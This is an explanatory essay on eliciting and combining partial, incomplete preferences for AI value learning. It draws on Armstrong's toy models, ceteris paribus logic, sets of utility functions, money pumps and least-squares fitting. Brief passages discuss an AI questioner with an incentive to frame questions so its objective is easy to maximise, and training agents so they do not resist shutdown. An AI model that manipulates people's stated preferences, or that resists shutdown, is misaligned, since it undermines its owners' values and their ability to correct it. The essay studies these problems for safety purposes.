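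Armstrong's second definition, in *Toy model piece 1: partial preferences revisited*, makes a partial preference a preorder. This is a relation "at most as good as" in which every world is at most as good as itself, and if w₁ is at most as good as w₂ and w₂ is at most as good as w₃, then w₁ is at most as good as w₃. A preorder can leave some pairs of worlds unranked. In the smiles example, a world with n smiling people is at most as good as a world with m smiling people if n ≤ m and everything else is the same. Worlds that differ in any other way are not ranked against each other.

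This definition is too permissive. A preorder can contain cycles, as in Armstrong's example of the belief that Australian cities get nicer as you go clockwise along the coast. It can also branch and rejoin in complicated ways, and turning such a structure into numbers takes an optimisation procedure. Armstrong told a reader that preorders could express everything he wanted but were a much less intuitive picture of how people think.

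The third definition, from September 2019, keeps the ladders and drops most of the rest. Take a finite set of worlds, each with its whole history, and a subset X of them. Let l be a map that sends each world in X to a different world, with no two worlds going to the same place. The preference is that

x is better than l(x), for every x in X

The map makes one specific change for the worse. For "a chocolate ice cream is better than a kick in the groin", l replaces the ice cream with the kick. For "n + 1 people is better than n", l removes one person. Applying it repeatedly gives a chain

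x, l(x), l(l(x)), …

in which each world is worse than the one before. The ice-cream chains have two worlds each. A population chain runs from the largest possible population down to zero. Because l is one-to-one, a chain never branches. Two worlds n steps apart on a chain differ by n units of utility, and if a chain returns to its start, all its worlds are equally good.

The map l also avoids a problem with splitting the world into foreground and background: some populations don't fit some backgrounds. An idyllic village might hold thousands of people and a civilisation spread across the stars might hold 10^20, but a village of 10^20 people makes no sense. The map avoids this because it only has to remove one person from a world that exists.

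Some ordinary preferences need more than one map. A person who would rather have either tea or coffee than nothing ranks two worlds directly above the same third world. A one-to-one map cannot represent this, so it takes one partial preference for tea and another for coffee. None of the three definitions specifies how much a step on one chain matters compared with a step on the same person's other chains.

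### The older theory of "other things being equal"

Armstrong suspected that someone had already designed something like this, and asked his readers whether they knew of it. Philosophers had, starting in the 1950s. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011), in *CP-nets*, quote an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who told his wife that a round table was better than a square one. He meant that a round table was better than a square one of similar height, wood, finish and price, not that any round table was better than any square one. Such preferences are usually called *ceteris paribus* preferences.

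Doyle and Wellman (1994), in *Representing Preferences as Ceteris Paribus Comparatives*, show why the qualification "other things being equal" is necessary. Suppose "high pay is better than low pay" meant that every well-paid job is at least as good as every badly paid one, and "short hours are better than long hours" worked the same way. By the first rule, a well-paid job with long hours is at least as good as a badly paid job with short hours. By the second rule, the reverse is true. The two jobs would therefore be equally good, and nobody could consistently prefer one to the other.

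The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright made the qualification precise in the 1960s. In his logic, preferring a raincoat to an umbrella means preferring it both with boots and without boots, and likewise for every other fact that the statement doesn't mention. Someone can hold this preference and still choose an umbrella with boots over a raincoat without them. *Everything Else Being Equal* (van Benthem, Girard and Roy, 2008) distinguishes von Wright's meaning from "all other things being *normal*". Preferring red wine to white, except with fish, is a preference of the "normal" kind. It fails von Wright's test because it reverses if both meals include fish.

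Armstrong's first definition requires the background to be the same on both sides, as von Wright did, and also to be normal. Normality is harder to formalise. Van Benthem and colleagues point out that there may be infinitely many normal conditions, or that nobody may know them all, and their logic leaves it to the modeller to supply them.

The older theory had also gone further in handling many preferences at once. A CP-net, short for conditional preference network, is a diagram in which each variable points to the variables whose preferred values depend on it. Boutilier and colleagues describe a diner who prefers fish soup to vegetable soup, and who wants white wine with fish soup and red wine with vegetable soup. These statements are enough to rank all four dinners:

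fish and white > fish and red > vegetable and red > vegetable and white

Each step changes only one thing. If no chain of arrows in the diagram leads back to its start, at least one ranking fits all the statements. A program can then find the best outcome by choosing each variable's best value in turn.

The gas-leak lamp has the same structure as the dinner. The owner prefers no leak, wants the lamp off when there is no leak, and wants it on when there is one. The ranking is therefore

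no leak, off > no leak, on > leak, on > leak, off

so a needless yellow light is better than an unannounced leak. Nobody had to assign a weight to either event. This works only because the leak reverses the preference about the lamp. If someone dislikes yellow lights equally in peace and war, the network cannot rank a peaceful day with the light against a war without it. Boutilier and colleagues stress that statements of this kind take no position on such trade-offs.

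A reader who recommended CP-nets to Armstrong noted that they don't produce a utility function, which Armstrong needed. McGeachie and Doyle (2002), in *Utility Functions for Ceteris Paribus Preferences*, had shown how to build one when all the features are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a programming tutor got an A in software engineering. Their algorithm draws an arrow from each outcome to every outcome that a stated preference ranks below it. If the statements are consistent, the arrows never form a loop, and there are several ways to assign numbers to the outcomes. In the example below, A is preferred to B, C to D, and D to both E and F, while G isn't in any stated preference.

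| Outcome | Longest path downwards | Number of outcomes below | Longest path in the graph minus longest path from above | One complete ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| G | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

All four functions respect every stated preference, but they disagree about comparisons the person didn't state. G is tied for last under the first two, tied for first under the third and last under the fourth. If G were an outcome that people had not thought to mention, an AI maximising the third function would treat it as at least as good as anything they had praised. A designer could keep a set of permitted functions instead of choosing one.

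The construction can also be slow, because N features give 2^N outcomes. Thirty features already give more than a billion.

The awkward case of the village of 10^20 people also has a precedent in Doyle and Wellman, who consider a population in which people are short if and only if they are fat. Someone who prefers taller people and thinner people has then expressed no preference between the short, fat people and anyone else, because no two people differ in only one of those attributes. Doyle and Wellman's more general theory replaces the separate attributes with a rule that specifies, for each comparison, which outcomes count as the same in other respects.

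By 2019, logicians and computer scientists had worked out what such statements mean, when they are consistent and how to turn them into numbers, but exceptions remained difficult. McGeachie (2007), in *The Local Geometry of Multiattribute Tradeoff Preferences*, gives the case of an investor who prefers stocks to bonds in general but bonds to stocks in a recession. Strict "other things being equal" statements of these two preferences contradict each other. Armstrong's usual-range condition removes the contradiction if a recession counts as unusual. McGeachie also set aside the problem of getting people to reveal their preferences, calling it hard and important. The older work mostly takes the statements as given, while Armstrong has to elicit them from a person.

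### One-step hypotheticals

Hardly any of a person's preferences are active at a given moment. In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, Armstrong observes that while writing he is thinking about how to explain his ideas, not about morality, politics or music. If somebody asked him about those, he could answer at once. He compares this to how translators cannot list everything they know about a language but can use that knowledge when they see a sentence.

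He therefore elicits preferences by asking one-step hypotheticals, which are short questions that make a person picture a situation and reach a preference, without a long argument and without putting the person in an unusual state of mind. He defines a person's basic preferences at a given time as the ones that such questions *would* produce. There could be millions of them, so an AI would have to predict most of the answers from a model of the person.

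Predicting a person's answers has one advantage over interviewing them, because in an interview the earlier questions can affect the later answers. *A small example of one-step hypotheticals* (Armstrong, 2019) uses the example of a person's attitude to a violin. Armstrong expects that attitude to change after one or two questions, which would taint the later answers. If the questions are hypothetical, each answer can be predicted as if its question were the first one asked. A commenter, tailcalled, asked whether the first answers might be the tainted ones. People often revise their snap judgements, so a method that collects only first reactions may miss what they would decide on reflection.

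Armstrong uses a question about the Notre-Dame fire to distinguish simple answers from composite ones. Should ten firefighters go in to save a relic said to be part of the True Cross if there is a 10% chance that all ten will die?

One simple answer is that no object of merely sentimental value is worth a human life. Another is that millions of people have worshipped the relic, so saving it easily justifies losing even ten lives. Each answer comes from one mental model and one comparison. Armstrong's own answer combines several considerations. He doubts that the relic is genuine, but he values it as a medieval object and thinks of the millions of people who might enjoy it. He treats the risk as equivalent to one certain death, since 10 × 0.1 = 1, and considers that firefighters accept danger and are probably young. He decides against the rescue but says he would change his mind if the risk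 were lower.

Armstrong counts the comparisons that went into this verdict as partial preferences, along with preferences about how to reason, such as his wish to avoid favouring the status quo. He doesn't count the verdict itself, because no single model contains it. This keeps partial preferences simple, but it leaves the hard part of the judgement, weighing a life against a relic, to whatever procedure later combines them.

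That procedure requires the strength of each preference relative to the others. People will give numbers if asked. McGeachie imagines a shopper who decides that one laptop is five times better than another without thinking carefully about what the number implies. An AI that took such figures literally could assign precise weights that mean little.

The AI also has to know what the person's concepts refer to. When someone thinks "I wish I were rich", some pattern in the brain stands for being rich, and the AI must connect it to bank balances and houses. Armstrong proposes that a pattern stands for wealth if knowing its state helps to predict how wealthy the person is. Each concept also has what he calls a web of connotations, the other things that normally go with it. For being rich, these include security, comfort and status. In everyday life it hardly matters which of these the brain pattern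 tracks, because they rise and fall together. The AI still has to avoid patterns so contrived that they match the world only by coincidence.

### Lower weight for extreme situations

A person can answer questions about heaven, hell or conscious plants, but Armstrong gives such answers less weight because the person has no experience of these situations and the usual connotations may not hold. For example, conscious plants might not be plants in the sense the person had in mind. People also expect lasting satisfaction from achieving their goals and often don't get it, so some of their answers about radically better lives are mistaken.

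*Models of preferences in distant situations* recommends avoiding distant situations that are morally ambiguous, such as a world with voluntary human slaves, instead of trying to work out what people would want there. A world with spaceships and the same morality as now is no problem, since it is basically today's world with more advanced technology.

Armstrong's *Toy model piece 3: close and distant situations* shows how to write down a partial preference. Each world in the model is described by how many smiling people it has and whether it has art. If the AI does nothing, there will be 45 smiling people and art. One partial preference is that more smiles are better, but it applies only to worlds with art and between 40 and 50 smiling people. This preference alone doesn't discourage the AI from leaving these worlds, so Armstrong adds a second one that ranks them above all others.

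Without the second preference, giving less weight to extreme situations in a reference set could be dangerous. If a designer reduced the weight of every preference about nuclear war because it is so extreme, the AI would focus less on the war and relatively more on the yellow light. The sensible rule is to give little weight to what people think they would want *after* a war, but full weight to their wish not to have one.

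### How elicitation goes wrong

The wording of a question can reverse people's answers, as in the psychological research by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman that McGeachie cites. Armstrong and Mindermann collect further examples. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. In survey research, the order of the questions changed how people described their values. In another study, some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other side.

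Armstrong and Mindermann use this evidence to argue that an AI cannot simply accept people's assessments of their own rationality. The same evidence counts against one-step hypotheticals, which also rely on people's answers. Asking each question as if it were the first removes the effect of order, but the wording can still influence the answer. Asking whether firefighters should risk their lives for an old piece of wood emphasizes the danger to them, while asking whether they should rescue a relic that millions have worshipped draws attention to the worshippers.

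Under Armstrong's definition, both answers are real partial preferences from different mental models, even if they conflict. Framing then matters because whoever writes the questions affects which preferences are collected and how often. A hundred questions about the relic could make it seem a hundred times as important unless the procedure groups similar answers. If the questioner is an AI that will later maximise the resulting function, it has a reason to ask questions that make that function easy to maximise. Armstrong therefore wants to remove any benefit the AI could get from influencing the answers.

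A question can also create the preference it was supposed to find. Someone who is asked whether fridge magnets should be in alphabetical order may picture a neat row of letters and say yes, despite never having cared about fridge magnets before. Armstrong acknowledges the problem and warns that longer conversations can produce more extreme preferences, which is why he limits the method to one step. But one step is enough to create the preference about magnets. His definition counts every preference that a short question would produce, so it doesn't distinguish a long-standing wish from one the question has just created. The difference may show up only in the strength of the preference, which is the least detailed part of the method.

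People sometimes give wrong answers about what they will want in the future. *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference* describes someone who wants apples today and will want oranges tomorrow, but wrongly expects to choose apples again. The post calls this a strong practical argument for assessing preferences over a period of time. A longer period would catch the mistake, but it would also give an AI more opportunity to change what the person wants.

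Other preferences depend on concepts that stop making sense in unfamiliar settings. Many people prefer "natural" products, and Armstrong suggests replacing the word with its connotations of healthy, traditional and non-polluting, which apply more widely. A vanilla flavouring made by engineered yeast might be healthy and non-polluting but not traditional, so the AI has to know which of these connotations the person cares about. Some people who oppose genetic modification would accept the same plant if a farmer had bred it by selection, while others object to the aim of redesigning the plant, whatever the method. The AI could not tell these two groups apart by asking a single question about "natural" food.

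One reader gave Armstrong a harder example, a preference for the existence of positive conscious experiences. An AI applying this preference outside ordinary life would have to decide whether an arbitrary physical system contains a mind that is enjoying itself. The reader considered this a very hard philosophical problem and doubted that standard machine learning could solve it. Armstrong agreed that it could not yet, and said the difficulty was in connecting concepts to the world. This limitation may be tolerable for a low-impact AI, because such an AI can stay within situations where people already agree about which things have minds.

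Another reader questioned whether people have "actual preferences" to compare an elicitation method's results with. The reader argued that a person is a collection of atoms and has preferences only according to some simplified model, which the AI chooses, so the most an AI can do is model people the way they want to be modelled. Armstrong answered that people have no *consistent* actual preferences, and that the aim is a good approximation that covers the contradictions. On either view, agreement with a person's other answers is a weak test of the results, because the same bias could affect all the answers.

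## Turning stated comparisons into a set of permitted functions

A person's stated comparisons rank some outcomes and leave many others unranked. A designer can keep every utility function that agrees with these comparisons and reject the rest. The remaining functions can serve as a reference set, or an AI can consult them directly when it chooses what to do. This avoids guessing at comparisons the person never made, but the AI needs a rule for cases in which the functions disagree.

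Unranked outcomes are different from equally good ones. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley describes an agent with no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If the two were equally good, adding a dollar to the egg would make the agent prefer the egg. If the agent still has no preference, its preferences are incomplete. No single utility function can represent them, because it would have to give the album the same number as the egg and the same number as the egg with the dollar. But the agent prefers the egg with the dollar to the egg alone, so those two need different numbers.

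### A set of functions instead of one

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that preferences over gambles match the expected values of some utility function if and only if they meet four conditions:

- Completeness: for any two gambles, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if p is at least as good as q, and q is at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r.
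- Independence: if p is better than q, it stays better when both are diluted with the same chance of a third gamble.
- Continuity: roughly, no outcome is so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs an ordinary gain.

In 1962 the game theorist Robert Aumann argued that even a rational person might not meet the first condition. He looked for a single function that agrees with every preference such a person does have. But nobody can work backwards from a function like that to the pairs the person left unranked. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, therefore use a set U of functions. They prove that preferences meet the other conditions, with continuity made slightly stronger, if and only if there is a set U such that

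p is at least as good as q exactly when E(u given p) ≥ E(u given q) for every u in U

The theorem covers any finite list of outcomes and many infinite ones. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2014) add in *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences* that the preferences are complete exactly when one function is enough to represent them.

A few answers fall far short of a full set of preferences over gambles, but the same rule extends them. If someone prefers both x and y to z, every function that agrees with those answers also ranks a coin toss between x and y above z, so the AI can infer that preference without asking. The inference relies on independence and the other conditions. *On the hierarchical nature of partial preferences over lotteries* (Sauro, 2017) shows that six textbook versions of these conditions are equivalent when preferences are complete, but not when they are incomplete.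 A designer therefore has to choose a version, and some versions conflict with certain kinds of answers.

Since rescaling a function changes none of its rankings, the preferences don't fix the scale of the functions in the set.

### Four outcomes and 24 rankings

Suppose the only things that vary are whether the yellow light is on and whether there is a war. There are four outcomes, which can be put in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders without ties. Now suppose a person makes three statements:

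1. With the light off, peace is better than war.
2. With the light on, peace is better than war.
3. Peace with the light on is better than war with the light off.

The first statement rules out half the rankings and leaves 12. The second leaves 6, and the third leaves 5.

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Dark peace | Lit peace | Dark war | Lit war |
| B | Dark peace | Lit peace | Lit war | Dark war |
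| C | Lit peace | Dark peace | Dark war | Lit war |
| D | Lit peace | Dark peace | Lit war | Dark war |
| E | Lit peace | Lit war | Dark peace | Dark war |

U_y, the function that treats the yellow light as an unthinkable disaster, conflicts with all three statements. It gives peace and war the same value whenever the light is the same, and it ranks a dark war above a lit peace. The third statement rules out only one ranking that the other two allow, which is, from best to worst, dark peace, dark war, lit peace, lit war. Excluding that ranking is important because otherwise a designer could make U_y fit the statements by adding a very small penalty for war.

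Ranking E shows that the person has not said enough. A function that gives this ranking is the reverse of U_y, because it can treat the absence of a yellow light as worse than war. A fourth statement, that peace without the light is better than war with it, rules out E and leaves A to D.

Even ranking A permits an absurd function, because a ranking shows which outcome is worse but not by how much. One such function gives a dark peace the value 0, a lit peace −10^(10^10), a dark war one point less than a lit peace, and a lit war one point less than a dark war. This function agrees with all four statements, yet it makes switching on the light almost exactly as bad as starting a war. Rescaling it to run from 0 to 1 doesn't help, since switching on the light still accounts for nearly the whole range.

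### A gamble that limits the penalty

A preference about a gamble supplies the missing information. Suppose the person would rather have the light on for certain than take a 1-in-1,000 chance of war with the light off. Every permitted function must then satisfy

u(lit peace) ≥ 0.999 × u(dark peace) + 0.001 × u(dark war)

and rearranging gives

u(dark peace) − u(lit peace) ≤ 0.001 × [ u(dark peace) − u(dark war) ]

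The loss from the light can be at most a thousandth of the loss from the war. If the person would accept the light to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of war, the limit falls to a millionth.

This limits how bad the light can be but not how good. A penalty that counts gains as well as losses needs both limits. If the person prefers a dark peace for certain to a gamble with a 999-in-1,000 chance of a lit peace and a 1-in-1,000 chance of a dark war, then the light can add at most 1/999 of the value that the war would take away.

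To turn these functions into a reference set, the designer must still fix their scale, for example by setting the loss from a dark war to 1 in each. Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty is then 1 for starting that war and at most 1/999 for switching on the light. Turner wanted catastrophes to have at least ten times the penalty of any plan the designers want. Here, two answers about gambles are enough to make the war's penalty at least 999 times the light's.

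Some people would say they'd accept the light to avoid any chance of war, however small. The inequality must then hold for every probability above zero, so no permitted function can count the light as a loss. Someone who minds the light a little, but would still accept it to avoid any chance of war, violates the continuity condition. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) handle priorities of this kind with lexicographic utilities, which compare options on the most important matter first and use the next only to break ties. They apply this to shutdown instructions, which take priority over whatever task the AI is doing.

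### Features nobody asked about

The example works neatly because it has only two features. If the model also records whether a blue light is on, there are eight outcomes and 40,320 strict rankings. A function that treats the blue light as worse than war can agree with everything the person said about the yellow one. The method also permits functions in which air currents, or any other feature of the model that the questions left out, matter more than everything else, until someone states a preference that rules those functions out.

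A person can cover many features with one comparison, but the designer still has to specify the range of changes it applies to. For example, a person might say that any change to the air in the room is better than a one-in-a-million chance of war. "Any change" includes removing the oxygen, so the statement makes sense only for changes in the usual range.

Bad answers cause the opposite problem by removing functions that should have stayed. If a person prefers x to y under one wording and y to x under another, no function agrees with both answers. Benavoli and colleagues argue that people produce such contradictions when researchers force them to choose. They model a person who cares about two things and settles hard choices by weighting the two slightly differently each time. The person's answers then vary most when the two considerations favor different options, and an AI that assumes a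 single utility function would treat that variation as error.

In Benavoli and colleagues' model, the AI can act at once, do nothing, or defer to the person, who may approve the action or switch the AI off. The AI never defers if it sees the person as error-prone and is certain of its own estimate of what the person wants. If the person may answer "I can't compare these" and is otherwise rational, no other option is better than deferring under every utility function. This is a good reason to let people decline to answer. Benavoli and colleagues point out that the comparisons used to train language models usually don't allow it.

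### Choosing when the functions disagree

A cautious AI could take an action only if every permitted function ranks it at least as high as doing nothing. Under rankings A to D, it would never touch the yellow light, because some functions favour the light and others don't. Most useful actions change several things at once, and one side effect that the rankings don't settle is enough to block the whole plan. Shrinking the set would let the AI do more, but it requires people to answer more questions.

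A looser rule rejects an option only if every function ranks some other available option higher. This avoids paralysis, but after the first three statements it would let the AI choose a lit war over a dark peace, because ranking E puts the war higher.

Unanimity also has a less obvious problem. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, describes a consumer who likes apples and oranges but has no settled rate of exchange between them. The consumer has no preference between keeping what they have and gaining four apples for two oranges, or between keeping what they have and gaining four oranges for two apples. A coin toss between the two trades gains one apple and one orange on average. Let each permitted function count an apple as w and an orange as 1 − w, for some w between 0 and 1. The coin toss is then worth

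½ × [ 4w − 2(1 − w) ] + ½ × [ −2w + 4(1 − w) ] = 1

whatever w is. All the functions therefore favour the toss, and an AI acting for this consumer would take it, although the consumer prefers neither possible result to what they already had. Lederman finds this implausible enough to give up the independence condition. It is more troubling for an AI that is supposed to avoid side effects than for a shopper, since the owner has to live with the result and not with the average.

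An AI that must always reach a decision could choose the plan whose largest regret across all the permitted functions is smallest. Zhang and colleagues' robot also minimised its greatest regret when it chose its questions.

The most extreme function left in the set tends to determine what the AI does. Suppose a designer has sampled 100 functions that agree with the first three statements and scaled each so that war lowers utility by 1. In 99 of them the light raises utility by 0.01, because the owner can read by it, and in the other it lowers utility by 0.5. The greatest regret is 0.5 for switching the light on and 0.01 for leaving it off, so the AI leaves it off. If the person then says the light is no worse than a 1-in-1,000 chance of war, the designer must reject the extreme function. Even if the light lowers utility by 0.001 in its replacement, the most the new statement allows, the AI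 now switches the light on.

Regret also depends on the scale the designer chose for each function, since multiplying a function by 1,000 makes its regrets 1,000 times as large. And an option that the AI will never take can change its choice, as in this example with two functions:

| Plan | Value under function 1 | Value under function 2 | Greatest regret if only P and Q are available | Greatest regret if R is also available |
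|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Q | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| R | −5 | 4 | | 8 |

The AI chooses P at first, but switches to Q when it learns that R is possible.

*Partial Utilitarianism* (Danan 2022) studies a similar choice for a society whose members have incomplete preferences. Judging each option by its least favourable evaluation always gives an answer but violates independence. Suppose one plan scores 1 and 0 on two functions and another scores 0 and 1. Each has a worst case of 0, but a coin toss between them has an expected value of 0.5 on both functions, so the AI prefers to toss the coin. Once the coin lands, the chosen plan again has a worst case of 0, and the AI would rather toss again. Danan also analyses a two-stage procedure that ranks options by unanimity where that gives an answer and by their worst cases where it doesn't.

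Sauro prefers that the AI ask the user. In one example, Alice wants a phone and has preferences about its price, colour, brand and operating system, but no fixed way of trading them off. A software agent can discard every offer that is worse than another by her own standards and let her choose from the rest. This is clearly the best option for a phone, but it is less attractive for an AI that must act within seconds, or whose owner would have to answer thousands of questions about side effects even with methods that choose the questions efficiently.

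### Can others exploit an agent with incomplete preferences?

Many AI safety researchers have believed that an agent must maximise a single utility function or be open to exploitation. If they are right, a capable AI might not keep a set of functions for long.

The classic argument is a money pump, a series of trades that leaves an agent worse off by its own standards. An agent with Thornley's preferences might swap the egg for the album, since it doesn't prefer the egg. It might then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar, since it doesn't prefer the album to that either, and end up where it started but a dollar poorer.

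Thornley replies that the agent's preferences allow these trades but don't require them. The agent can adopt a rule of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the egg, it would keep the album rather than accept the egg minus a dollar. Thornley argues that if the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades, this rule never makes it act against its preferences. He adds that the theorems usually cited for the opposite view don't establish it. Some assume completeness and others don't address exploitation, while the Dutch book results, which concern bets that guarantee a loss, restrict an agent's degrees of belief but not its preferences. In *Pick the sugar*, Bradley uses the case of two holidays that nobody can compare, and also concludes that an agent can have incomplete preferences and still choose rationally over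 time.

John Wentworth and David Lorell gave a different argument in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). They imagine sharing a pizza, where either of them can veto a change of topping. John values mushroom at 2, pepperoni at 3 and anchovy at 1, while David values mushroom at 1, pepperoni at 2 and anchovy at 3. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John ranks anchovy last and David ranks it first.

In a simplified version of their example, John and David have a 50% chance of having mushroom and being offered anchovy, and a 50% chance of having anchovy and being offered pepperoni. John would veto the first trade, and David would veto the second.

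| Plan | Average for John | Average for David |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both trades | 1.5 | 2 |
| Accept both trades | 2 | 2.5 |
| Accept only anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Accept only pepperoni | 2.5 | 1.5 |

If they use their vetoes, they get the first row, but both would do better with the second. They therefore have a reason to sign a contract in advance that gives up the vetoes. They then behave as if they jointly ranked pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom. When the trades are not equally likely, a randomised contract can restore the balance. Wentworth and Lorell argue that a single agent with incomplete preferences has the same incentive to commit to a more complete ranking. They present this as an intuitive argument, and admit that their traders are short-sighted when they trade but far-sighted when they sign contracts.

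That mismatch is the weak point. An agent that plans ahead can compare whole plans and reject the first row without a contract. The other three rows remain acceptable because none of them is better than another for both people. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) states this approach as a formal rule and proves that an agent following it never ends up with a plan worse than another it could have chosen, even under uncertainty.

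But each of the three remaining plans matches some complete ranking, so the agent may still look as if it had a single utility function. Petersen responds with the example of a mule that can't compare hay and water. Once the mule starts walking, we can predict where it will end up, but it could have gone the other way. He also proves that when an agent meets options it hadn't foreseen, some options always remain unranked, however many choices it faces.

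Thornley and Petersen have the stronger argument about exploitation, but Wentworth and Lorell identify a real drawback of vetoing one step at a time, as a cautious AI with a reference set would naturally do. If the AI judges whole plans instead, it will accept both trades, and half the time John will have anchovy when he could have kept mushroom. The coin toss with the apples and oranges has the same structure. Judging each step protects every permitted function but misses opportunities that an AI could take by judging whole plans, if it allowed harm in some cases that is offset on average by gains in others.

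Recent experiments suggest that training can produce incomplete preferences, at least in gridworlds. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, discusses 2026 work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues. They want agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs, and so no reason to resist shutdown. Their agents learned to choose randomly between run lengths and to collect nearly as many coins as possible within whichever length they got. These preferences pass the egg-and-dollar test for incompleteness, since adding a coin to the longer run doesn't make the agent choose it.

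Thorstad objects that neutral agents can collect far less than ordinary ones. If a short run offers one coin and a long run offers 100, a perfectly neutral agent averages 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent gets 100, and the gap grows without limit as the long run improves. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness ignores this loss. Their agents also had a reward designed to keep them neutral and couldn't rewrite their own preferences, so the experiments don't test Wentworth and Lorell's prediction. Choosing at random between unranked outcomes is only acceptable if the person has ranked everything that matters. After the first three statements about the yellow light, peace with the light off and war with the light on are still unranked, so a random choice between them could pick the war.

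## Combining partial preferences into one utility function

If a designer combines a person's partial preferences into one utility function, they no longer need a rule for when the permitted functions disagree. Armstrong's 2019 research agenda aims to construct such a function. An AI would maximise it, so any mistake in it could affect everything the AI does.

### Why Armstrong wants a single function

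In his interview with the Future of Life Institute, Armstrong says he wants a utility function because it is stable, not because he especially admires utility functions. He expects people to get better at modifying their own minds, and he thinks that preferences without a utility function behind them will then drift until they settle into one. Which one they settle into could depend on accidents, such as the order in which options are offered. Someone might swap a chocolate mousse for a cherry pie and the cherry pie for a maple pie, then notice the cycle when offered the mousse again and stop, keeping the maple pie. Armstrong would rather choose the function deliberately at the start.

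He also says that agents without a utility function lose value, which Thornley and Petersen dispute. But his point about order still holds, because under Thornley's rule an agent's choices depend on which options it has already turned down.

### Adding up five preferences

In the agenda's original procedure, the AI groups similar partial preferences, extends each group to compare all possible worlds, puts the results on a common scale and adds them, weighted by strength. Armstrong expects this to resolve most contradictions through compromise. For instance, an altruist with murderous tendencies could do charity work and play violent computer games.

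Armstrong's *Toy model piece #5* (2019) shows that simply adding partial preferences together goes wrong even when they don't contradict each other. In its example, a person has five preferences of equal strength. Each one adds half a point to the better outcome, subtracts half a point from the worse one and adds nothing to the rest.

| Preference | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | ½ | −½ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
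| B over C | 0 | ½ | −½ | 0 | 0 |
| A over C | ½ | 0 | −½ | 0 | 0 |
| B over D | 0 | ½ | 0 | −½ | 0 |
| B over E | 0 | ½ | 0 | 0 | −½ |
| Total | 1 | 1 | −1 | −½ | −½ |

A and B tie, although the person directly preferred A to B. B gains points because the person prefers it to D and E, which they never compared with A. If they also prefer B to some outcome F, B scores higher than A. Only total points count, so outcomes that appear in more comparisons have more chances to gain them.

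The gap between A and C is also too large. The first two preferences alone would put A one point above C. The third follows from them, yet adding it doubles the gap.

### Fitting the gaps instead

Armstrong's replacement treats the strength of each preference as a target for the gap between two outcomes. The AI picks the function whose gaps come closest to the targets, measured by the sum of the squared errors. Only gaps matter, so we can set B to 0 and write a, c, d and e for the other values. The sum is then

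(a − 1)² + (−c − 1)² + (a − c − 1)² + (−d − 1)² + (−e − 1)²

The last two terms vanish when d = e = −1. To find a and c, set the slope of the sum to zero in each direction:

- For a: (a − 1) + (a − c − 1) = 0, so 2a − c = 2
- For c: (c + 1) − (a − c − 1) = 0, so 2c − a = −2

The solution is a = 2/3 and c = −2/3. A is now above B, and B is halfway between A and C. The three targets for these outcomes cannot all be met, because gaps of 1 from A to B and from B to C would make a gap of 2 from A to C, but the person stated 1. The fitted gap from A to C is 4/3, and each of the three gaps misses its target by 1/3. Adding a preference for B over F would put F at −1 and change nothing else.

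When preferences differ in strength, Armstrong also weights each squared error by the strength w, so each term becomes w × (gap − w)². He assumes that people who only slightly prefer one thing to another don't mind much if the AI gets the order wrong. If a partial preference compares several pairs, the AI averages the squared errors over them.

The least-squares fit is less sensitive to repetition than addition. If an AI asks the same question 100 times and adds the answers, the gap becomes 100 times as large. With the fit, repeated answers move the gap towards the stated strength but never past it, though they count for more when they conflict with other preferences.

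Statisticians use a very similar fit to rank things from incomplete comparisons. HodgeRank, which Xiaoye Jiang, Lek-Heng Lim and colleagues published in 2011, splits a set of comparisons into a part that a list of scores can reproduce exactly and a cyclic part that no scores can reproduce. The larger the cyclic part, the less the ranking can be trusted. In the five-preference example, the squared errors add up to 1/3 and the squared strengths to 5, so only one fifteenth of the total is cyclic. HodgeRank also keeps the size of a gap separate from the weight of the evidence for it (such as how many people compared the pair), while Armstrong merges them.

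### What the fit does with cycles

Suppose the person choosing a dessert prefers cherry to chocolate with strength 3, maple to cherry with strength 2 and chocolate to maple with strength 1. Utility differences around a cycle must add up to zero, but these strengths add up to 6. If all errors count equally, the fit subtracts 2 from each strength, leaving differences of 1, 0 and −1. Cherry and maple then tie, with chocolate one point below them. The cyclic part makes up 12/14 of the sum of the squared strengths, so the ranking reflects little of what the person said.

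With Armstrong's weights, the fit changes the stronger preferences less. It places maple 0.36 above cherry and cherry 1.91 above chocolate, which reverses the weakest preference. If all three strengths are equal, the desserts tie. The method therefore always returns an answer, even where it would be better to ask the person again.

### Outcomes that nobody compared

Two outcomes are linked, and so belong to the same group, if a chain of comparisons connects them. The fit determines the difference in utility between outcomes in the same group, but not between outcomes in different groups, because the AI can move a whole group up or down without changing any of the errors. Armstrong gives every group the same average utility. A reader of *Toy model piece #5* asked why, and was told that nothing so far distinguishes the groups and that any later preference between them can be added.

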